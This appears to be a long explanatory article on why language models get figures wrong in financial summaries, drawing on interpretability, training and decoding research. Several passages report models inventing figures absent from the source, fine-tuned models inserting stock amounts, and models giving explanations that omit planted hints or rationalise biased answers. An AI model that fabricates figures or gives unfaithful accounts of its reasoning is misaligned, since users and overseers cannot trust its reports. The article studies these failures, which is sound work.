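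Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often pass larger calculations to a software tool. The model writes an expression, and the tool evaluates it and returns the result as text. This removes carry errors, but the model still has to choose the formula, copy the inputs from the table and copy the result into the summary. If the model takes Tarnbrook's operating income from 2024 and its revenue from 2025, the tool will correctly divide 149.5 by 1,234.5 and return 12.1%. The true operating margin is 12.0%, which is so close that a reader would have little reason to suspect the calculation mixed two years.

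## Why a model fills a gap instead of leaving it

A model that misreads a column still takes its figure from the document, but Bing also gave a forecast for Gap's operating margin when Gap's release contained none. It could have left the forecast out or written that Gap had not given one. A model may supply a missing figure from its stored knowledge, and its training affects whether it offers a figure or declines.

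### When stored knowledge offers a different figure

Suppose a well-known retailer has had an operating margin near 13% for years, and its new release reports 9%. After the model writes "Operating margin was", the attention heads that copy from the release raise the score of 9. The MLP layers may raise the score of 13, because that figure often appeared with the company's name in the training text. If the heads add 6 points to 9 and the MLP layers add 4 to 13, then 9 gets 88% of the two numbers' combined probability. If the heads match the right cell only weakly and add 3 points, 13 gets 73%. These scores are invented, but they show how a model could write the old margin even though the release it is summarising contains the new one.

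Researchers study this competition by creating a conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on models that write code, describes the usual procedure. Researchers first ask the model a question without any document, to record its stored answer. They then add a text that contradicts this answer, ask again, and note whether the model gives the stored answer, the text's answer, or another one.

How often models follow a passage that contradicts a stored answer varies widely across the experiments compared in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). When Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name in 2021, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues instead gave models fluent passages that supported the contradictory answer, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the difference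 to the quality of the evidence. The amount of evidence also matters. In another experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. A margin that appears in only one table cell has much less evidence behind it.

Models can also follow a text too readily. On questions that required stored knowledge, plausible but contradictory text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. This tendency mostly helps in a summary, where the model is supposed to follow the document.

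Models may rely less on a supplied text for facts that change over time. In tests described in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text influenced models' answers least for these facts, and whether a fact changes over time predicted that influence better than the fact's popularity did. Revenue changes every year, so it seems to belong in this group, although the tests used general questions rather than filings.

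### Altered figures in company filings

In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, Du and Tang (2025) took 99 questions about real companies' finances, such as their net income and current ratios, and changed the figures in the evidence so that they conflicted with the real ones. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, then answered from short packets of text or structured data. In a harder version, the packets also included the original figures, labelled as belonging to an earlier period, a different unit or one segment of the company.

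The models gave the altered figure, with a correct citation, 99.7% of the time. When the original figures were also present as decoys, they did so 99.5% of the time, or about three failures in 594 responses. This is the best evidence that stored figures rarely override a filing when the right line is easy to find.

Du and Tang did not establish that the models had memorised the original figures. The models declined every question when given no evidence, so there is no record of a memorised answer that the altered figure would have had to override. The packets were also far shorter than a 10-K, and each question named the figure to report.

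The models did much worse when they had to work from passages found by searching the filings. The table covers the 432 questions in Du and Tang's main experiment, which used unaltered figures.

| Source of the passages | Correct and properly cited | Declined | Wrong value | A needed fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 47.2% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| Search that kept table rows and cells together | 58.8% | 3.4% | 19.4% | 16.4% |

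The middle two columns count only questions for which the passages contained every needed fact. With the tables intact, the models declined to answer far less often and gave more correct answers, but also nearly twice as many wrong values. So how often a model answers depends partly on how the document is presented to it.

### Copying heads against MLP layers

An influential account of what happens inside the model comes from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*. They studied Llama 2 7B using answers and news summaries in which people had marked the unfaithful statements. For each token the model wrote, they calculated two kinds of score:

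- The document score measures how closely an attention head's source text matches what the model is writing. It takes the 10% of source tokens that the head attended to most, averages the model's final internal states for them, and computes the cosine similarity with the state at the current token.
- The stored-knowledge score measures how much an MLP layer changes the model's prediction. It converts the internal state into next-token probabilities before and after the layer, and measures the difference.

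Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher average document scores in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones. The later MLP layers had higher stored-knowledge scores in unfaithful responses. Sun and colleagues concluded that the heads sometimes missed the relevant text, but more often the model lost the information after the heads had found it.

They then added noise to the copying heads' attention or amplified the later MLP layers. Either change made faithful responses less likely, and did so more than the same change to other components. This shows that faithful responses depended on the copying heads, but not that a fault in those heads caused the unfaithful ones. In a second experiment, they tested this more directly by strengthening the heads and weakening the MLP layers whenever the scores suggested that a response might be unfaithful. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat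 more truthful.

The name of the second score can be misleading, because a layer may change the prediction for reasons unrelated to a stored fact. The score was lower when the model had already learned the right answer. A high score may therefore mean that the model lacks useful knowledge and is guessing, rather than that a strong memory is overriding the document.

Sun and colleagues built a detector that adds the weighted stored-knowledge scores and subtracts the weighted document scores. For Llama 2 7B, the better version of the detector ranked a randomly chosen unfaithful response above a randomly chosen faithful one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

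The later paper *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads promoting answers from the text and heads promoting stored answers switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changed slightly. The combined effect of changing several heads was not always the sum of their separate effects. An engineer therefore cannot rely on finding the "document heads" once and strengthening them for every filing.

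### A circuit that declines by default

If a model has no answer in the document or in memory, it can still invent one. To trace what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline, Anthropic researchers asked it about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and wrote that it had no definitive record of him.

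The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features and input tokens that contributed to the first token of the apology. Features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed more strongly towards the apology. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any chat between a user and an assistant, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the push towards declining.

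For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The researchers tested this account by changing the features:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | The model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | The model sometimes wrote a word such as "Hypothetical" |
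| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | This was not enough to make the model decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher | Activate "known answer" | The model invented an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher | Suppress "known answer" | The model eventually declined |

In the Karpathy case, the model first made an error that nobody had induced, crediting Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, and this recognition apparently led it to answer even though it could not correctly name a paper he wrote.

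The third row of the table is a reason not to treat this circuit as complete. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando and colleagues, found something similar in other models. It identified internal patterns for known and unknown players, films, songs and cities. Adding these patterns could make a chat model refuse questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones. The patterns were found in a model without chat training, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

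### Familiar names in a summary

All these questions required the model to recall stored facts. In a summary, the answer is usually in the text, and the model has to copy it whether or not it recognises the company. Models do this for unfamiliar names too. In the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, models that read invented tables usually found the right cell. Supplied text must therefore be able to override any default to decline to answer, but the Anthropic researchers did not trace how.

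The circuit is more relevant when a user asks for something the document lacks. If an analyst asks for a famous company's margin forecast for next year and the release doesn't contain one, the company's name might still activate the "known answer" features. The model would then produce a plausible forecast instead of writing that the release has none. This would fit Bing's forecast for Gap, but it is a guess, because the circuit was found in a different model.

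A familiar name might also change how a model uses the evidence it is given. A forum post, *entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, tested Llama 3.1 with Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary. The effect of recognising her name on the model's judgements depended on the surrounding evidence. This is only weak support for the idea because the post tested a single name.

The sentence a model has already begun also limits what it can write next. Once a summary reads "For 2026, the company expects an operating margin of", almost any grammatical ending needs a number. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku had started to answer a request it should have declined, and it usually switched to declining only when it began a new sentence. A model filling in a fixed template may face the same difficulty, because the template has already created the gap.

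### Why training produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and the paper argues that this can lead it to invent facts even if the text contains no errors.

The argument links writing an answer to a simpler task, judging whether an answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities can serve as the judge: a response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

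err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are errors, err_judge is the share of the test that it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text give to the responses that the judge accepts.

The inequality follows from the two ways of misjudging a response. Suppose the judge accepts a share f of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so they make up at least f of what the model writes. Suppose the judge also rejects valid responses that make up a share m of the training text. A calibrated model gives all rejected responses a total probability of m. Valid responses make up at most |V|/|E| of that, so rejected errors make up at least m − |V|/|E|. Accepted and rejected errors therefore add up to at least f + m −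 |V|/|E|. Valid responses and errors each make up half the test, so f + m is twice the rate of misjudgement.

Birthdays are the paper's main example. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test, at least about 19.5% of its responses will be wrong. No pattern lets a model work out a birthday it has rarely seen. The paper therefore estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

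Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that errors are inevitable, because a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise writes "I don't know" would make none. But the first stage of training rewards matching the probabilities in ordinary text, which such a program would not do.

### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but the second argument is that most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for declining.

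"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a guess gains points on average only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% it should be 3 points, though the paper gives 2.

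The theory has several weaknesses. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, a statement counted as a fact if it could appear in the training documents, with no separate test of whether it was true. The 2025 paper adds prompts, which the earlier version left out, and the response "I don't know", but it still divides responses into valid and wrong, so a rounding error counts the same as an invented profit. The scoring argument shows which strategy earns the most points, but it doesn't show that training has taught models to use that strategy. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different scoring rules to see whether it guessed less.

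### How often leading models guess

If right-or-wrong tests were the whole explanation, one might expect leading models to guess at similar rates, since their developers compete on many of the same tests. They do not. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience and calculates:

Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

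The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". In late October 2026 it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and the one with a 4% rate would give one or two.

The habit can also change between versions of one developer's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. This suggests that developers have considerable control over how much their models guess, whether or not they use the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small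 model.

The test measures how well models recall facts without a document, so these rates do not predict errors in summaries. A model that declines nearly every question it cannot answer from memory could still read the wrong column of a table.

### From recalled facts to summaries

In principle, the inequality also applies to summaries, with the instruction and document as the prompt and unfaithful summaries as the errors. But the document changes the size of the terms. The model can look up Tarnbrook's margin in the table, whereas nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. A model that reads the table well should rarely confuse 12.0% with 13.0%, so the inequality allows its error rate to be very low.

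Errors in reading a document resemble another of the paper's examples. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model for the task rather than missing knowledge, and note that a search tool may not help with such errors.

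The inequality is also harder to apply to a varied set of documents. The version for prompts replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A long filing has a vast number of valid summaries, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the prompts include both, the ratio being subtracted is so large that the inequality no longer rules anything out.

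The argument about scoring applies more directly, but having the source document also makes the problem easier to fix. When a release gives no forecast, "the company gave no forecast" is the correct answer, and a grader with the release can give it full marks. Some tests still reward filling the gap. FAITH, for example, hid a figure and gave credit only for restoring it. Human raters could also encourage models to fill gaps if they prefer summaries that look complete, though Kalai and colleagues did not study this.

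### Fine-tuning on financial text

A model can also learn to fill gaps from the summaries it trains on. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested this with Mistral 7B, a small open model that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned (further trained) one version on about 1,000 examples in the style of financial reports, and another on those examples plus 500 on financial concepts and 2,000 on calculation.

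Each version summarised 240 short inputs, 80 from real 10-Ks and 160 synthetic. Half the inputs contained amounts, such as revenue in dollars. A program then searched each summary for amounts with a currency marker that were not in the input.

| | Original model | Financial style | Style, concepts and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Inputs without amounts | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
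| Inputs with amounts | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |

The table shows the share of summaries with at least one invented amount. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but its results give 90.8%.

The second row is the most reliable because its inputs contain no amounts, so any amount in the summary must come from somewhere else. With real 10-Ks, the program wrongly flagged some amounts that the original model had copied correctly, and it may have made the same mistake with the fine-tuned versions.

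Many of the same invented figures appeared in summary after summary. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first fine-tuned version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's, whatever the input was about. One input reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had risen 142%, without giving an amount. The original model kept the 142%. The first fine-tuned version wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%, and added a decline in operating income. Li and Liu conclude that the models had memorised what a financial summary usually contains and inserted it regardless of the source.

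Training on calculation improved the model's arithmetic. A version trained only on calculation came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model never did. But none of the calculation examples showed when to leave a number out.

It is less clear that the calculation examples made invention worse. To separate their effect from that of the amount of training, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial style alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, 26.2 percentage points fewer than the version trained on the same number of mixed examples. But it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, so it had fewer chances to invent anything. Li and Liu accept that this repetition lowered the 64.6% figure, but they describe the 26.2-point difference as unaffected, even though they calculated it from that figure.

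These results come from a small model and a narrow set of training examples, so they do not show that financial training is always harmful. Fin-R1, another model trained for finance, did better than GPT-5 on Fin-RATE's questions about a single passage. The training examples in Li and Liu's experiment taught the models a format that always had a place for revenue and cash flow, and the models filled those places even when the source did not give that information.

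## Why one word is chosen over another, and what the model says about it

Whether the next token is a copied figure, an invented one or an ordinary verb, software selects it in the same way. It converts the logits into probabilities using this formula, in which zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a summary of Tarnbrook's release has reached the word "Revenue", and only four words can follow. With invented logits, the formula gives these probabilities:

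| Next word | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 2.0 | 49% | 40% | 34% |
| increased | 1.8 | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| grew | 1.5 | 18% | 25% | 27% |
| fell | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature favours the tokens with the highest logits, and a high one evens out the probabilities. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the token with the highest logit every time. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

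Tarnbrook's revenue rose 7.3%, so "rose", "increased" and "grew" are all correct, and a random draw can choose among them without misleading anyone. "Fell" would be an error, but the draw would produce it in about 20 of 1,000 summaries at a temperature of 1, and in about one of 1,000 at a temperature of 0.5. The model's computation before the draw would be the same whether the word drawn was "fell" or "rose", so a model can write a wrong word even when it has scored a right one highest.

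Lowering the temperature prevents most errors of this kind but can make others more likely. If the model had misread the table and given "fell" the highest logit, a low temperature would make it write "fell" more often. The line between a synonym and a change of meaning can also be unclear. "Revenue grew" and "revenue edged up" could both describe a rise of 7.3%, but "edged up" suggests a smaller increase.

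### One word that steers the rest

An earlier word can determine the verb before the model reaches it. A sentence about Tarnbrook that begins with "Operating income" should continue with "fell", and one that begins with "Adjusted operating income" should continue with "rose". Someone who asks why the summary reported a rise would learn little from the probabilities at "rose", because the choice that mattered was "Adjusted", three words earlier.

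Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find such choices. They first had GPT-3.5 write an answer to a question. At each token of that answer, they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, put it in place of the original, and had the model write the rest 30 times. A second model then extracted the final answer from each version. They combined the results as follows:

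oₜ = Σ_w p(w) × oₜ,w

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at position t, and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after that token. Suppose that a summary of Tarnbrook's release starts with "Operating" 60% of the time and "Adjusted" 40% of the time, and that 10% of the "Operating" summaries and 95% of the "Adjusted" ones describe profit as rising. Before the first word, the chance of a summary that describes profit as rising is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 95%, or 44%. After the first word, it is either 10% or 95%.

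GPT-3.5 produced jumps like this when it had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, its most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then it wrote "Mia", and the answer became Mia Sara, who has a different birth year. Some jumps came at tokens that look unimportant. In a maths problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

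Bigelow and colleagues tested about 30 questions per task. They detected at least one sharp change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions, 7% of short stories, and none of the answers about coin flips. Writing a story is the closest of these tasks to writing a summary, but the test recorded only which of two set endings each story had, and a summary can change in many more ways.

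*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on two newer but small models, suggests that forks are rarer than they first appear. Much of the apparent change in the distribution of answers from one token to the next was noise from taking too few samples. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so using 200 instead of 30 makes it about 2.6 times smaller. With hundreds of samples per token, the distribution barely changed for long stretches and shifted sharply at only a few points. Neither study tested summaries, but if they behave in the same way, most individual words make little difference to the message, and an investigator could concentrate on the few that matter. The method is also expensive, since the 2024 version used about a million tokens, or $2, per answer.

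An unsupported statement can also begin with a single uncertain choice. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses, including summaries, in which people had marked the hallucinated tokens. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. The first token of a hallucinated passage had higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary token almost 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For later tokens in the passage, the figure was only slightly above 50%. For example, once a summary of Tarnbrook's release reads "Revenue grew on strong demand in", an unsupported "Europe" is a likely next word. The typical hallucinated passage was six to eight tokens long, so most of its tokens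 had about the same entropy as accurate text.

High entropy does not reliably indicate an error, however. The four-word example has an entropy of about 1.7 bits at T = 1, almost all of it from the choice between synonyms. An even split between "rose" and "fell" has an entropy of only 1 bit, but half of the resulting summaries would be wrong.

### Different output at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the same model and prompt often produce different text even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

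All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave the physicist's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. One user's logits therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

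Such a small shift changes the text only when two tokens nearly tie. In one case from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the rest of the answer followed from a different word.

The effect was largest for models that write out long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For the two models that did not reason at length, the standard deviation was less than 2 points. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

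Thinking Machines rewrote its software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower, and in a separate test a batch of short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26.

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured the problem in financial tasks at IBM. One task was to answer questions about the 10-Ks of three large banks, using passages retrieved by a search. Another, which they called summarisation, was to write client messages with a fixed disclaimer. They ran each task 16 times and counted the identical outputs.

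| Model | 10-K questions, T = 0 | 10-K questions, T = 0.2 | Client messages, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are inherently less repeatable and unsuitable for regulated work. The Thinking Machines result contradicts this, because a model with almost twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B became perfectly repeatable after a change of software. The measure also counted a single changed character as a difference, so the table does not show how often a figure changed.

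Newer models can still reach different conclusions when they repeat the same task. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each model analysed the same financial data three times. When the data contained no real effect, all three conclusions matched in 80% of cases for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. Each run was a whole analysis, so these figures reflect many more choices than a short summary would involve.

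Stable averages can hide this variation. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records for a research review. The model kept 493 records in one run and 509 in the other, but its decisions differed on 94 records. A summarising model could likewise make errors at a steady rate but in different summaries each time.

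An analyst who reruns a prompt on the same document may therefore be unable to reproduce a wrong figure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, so the analyst may not be able to set it to zero.

When a model answers the same questions repeatedly, its descriptions probably vary less than its explanations. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Its answers to descriptive questions, such as what data the paper used, had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for all questions. Its answers to questions about reasons varied more. In a financial summary, the explanation for a rise in revenue may change between runs more than the figure does.

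### Words prepared in advance

A model can prepare a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to find the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, so part of the explanation for "like" was a word the model had not yet written. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to lead up to "habit".

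They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the successes they list ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some of the features.

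*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test for planning. An internal representation of a future word counts as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also to write a context that suits it. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future tokens are easy to predict, but it does not need to plan them.

Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" when it should have. The smallest two always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases where the model had failed.

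Financial summaries contain many choices like this, since "an" can lead to "increase" and "a" to "decrease". A model that plans ahead can choose the article based on the direction of the change. One that does not might write "a" by default and then need a noun that fits. The statement could still be true, because the model could write "a rise". In a related test, the smaller models could often work out the right number but chose the wrong verb before it, producing ungrammatical sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

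The Qwen models did much less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, these models usually used attention to retrieve the rhyming sound. The result from Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not apply to other models. Neither study examined whether a model plans the message of a summary before writing it.

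Possible continuations found in a model's internal state are not always evidence of a plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the state can reveal them simply because it represents the current situation, or because the tool that reads the state has learned to reconstruct them.

### What "why this word?" can mean

People who ask why a model wrote "rose" may want to know different things, and each calls for different evidence.

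| Question | Possible answer for "Revenue rose" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the document led to it? | The two revenue figures | Swap the figures and run the model again |
| Which internal process produced it? | Attention heads copied both figures, and later layers compared them | Change the internal activity and see whether the word changes |
| Which training data made it likely? | Many earnings reports that use "revenue rose" | Train a model without those reports |
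| Why this word and not another? | Depends on the other word | Compare the two logits |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Swapping the figures could show that the word depends on them without showing how the model compared them. The question about training data is usually the hardest for outsiders, who have neither the data nor the means to retrain a large model. Li and Liu could link their models' tendency to invent amounts to financial training examples because they had chosen the examples themselves.

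The question about alternatives has a simple mathematical form. Dividing one probability by another removes the sum in the formula, so only the difference between the two logits matters:

p(rose) / p(fell) = exp((z_rose − z_fell) / T)

In the four-word example at T = 1, "rose" is about 20 times as likely as "fell" but only 1.2 times as likely as "increased". Adding the same amount to two words' logits does not change how likely one is relative to the other. Tarnbrook's revenue figures support "rose" and "increased" equally, so they can explain why the model did not write "fell", but not why "rose" was more likely than "increased". That difference may come from stylistic patterns learned in training. If the model wrote "increased" despite its lower logit, it did so because of the random draw.

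### Asking the model

Asking a model why it chose a word may not reveal how it chose it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, the method taught in school. Its circuit had instead combined a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its own method of adding developed separately during training.

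A model explains an answer in further forward passes, after giving it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees that these passes use the information that produced the answer. The model could instead construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. If a summary wrongly gives Tarnbrook's operating margin as 13.0% and an analyst asks why, the model might reply that it read the 2024 column by mistake, but anyone with the table and the wrong answer could make the same guess.

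*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model for an explanation at the same time as its answer can influence the decision. A summary with reasons attached may therefore differ from the one the model would otherwise have written.

### Testing the stated reasons

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might lead a model to judge that Jordan wants to take the credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. For Tarnbrook, a researcher could add "adjusted" to a row label, see whether the summary changed, and check whether the model's explanation mentioned the label.

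Models often fail such tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models used hints that researchers had planted in their prompts but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, models mostly rationalised their biased answers without referring to the bias.

*What Would Falsify It?* points out that these tests can't show why an explanation omits a known cause. The model may not have used that cause when writing the explanation, or it may have used it without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

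In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the model's real reasoning. Their method picks out a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. It then traces the internal activity behind those tokens and compares its structure with that of the written reasoning. A large mismatch suggests that the written reasoning is unfaithful. The method outperformed others on four datasets, but the labels in those datasets are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so matching them does not prove that the method recovered the model's real reasoning.

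There is also evidence that a model's explanations contain information about how it behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answered a question and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how the first would answer a modified question, both with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations improved the predictions, and they helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This counts against the idea that a model's explanation contains only what any observer could have said, although an explanation can improve predictions without describing the model's internal process.

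### Whether models can report their own states

A model's explanation of its word choice would be more credible if the model had some access to its own internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence for such access as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that they did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. But Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This second result is more relevant to why a model preferred "rose" to "increased", because that question is also about the probabilities it gives to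 words.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' access to their internal states more directly. Researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and then asked the model about its state. When they injected the pattern for text in capital letters, for example, a model could report an "overly intense, high-volume" concept. The models' reports were sometimes accurate, but the paper warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion and that the injections put models in an unnatural situation.

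A model might give the right answer in such a test only because the injection makes it more likely to write related words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reduced this problem by injecting the concept during one turn of a conversation and removing it before the model was questioned in the next. The visible text was the same with and without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether there had been an injection and which concept it was. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that changing internal states changed the reports.

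An internal state can also affect what a model writes without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state more often than in control tests in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

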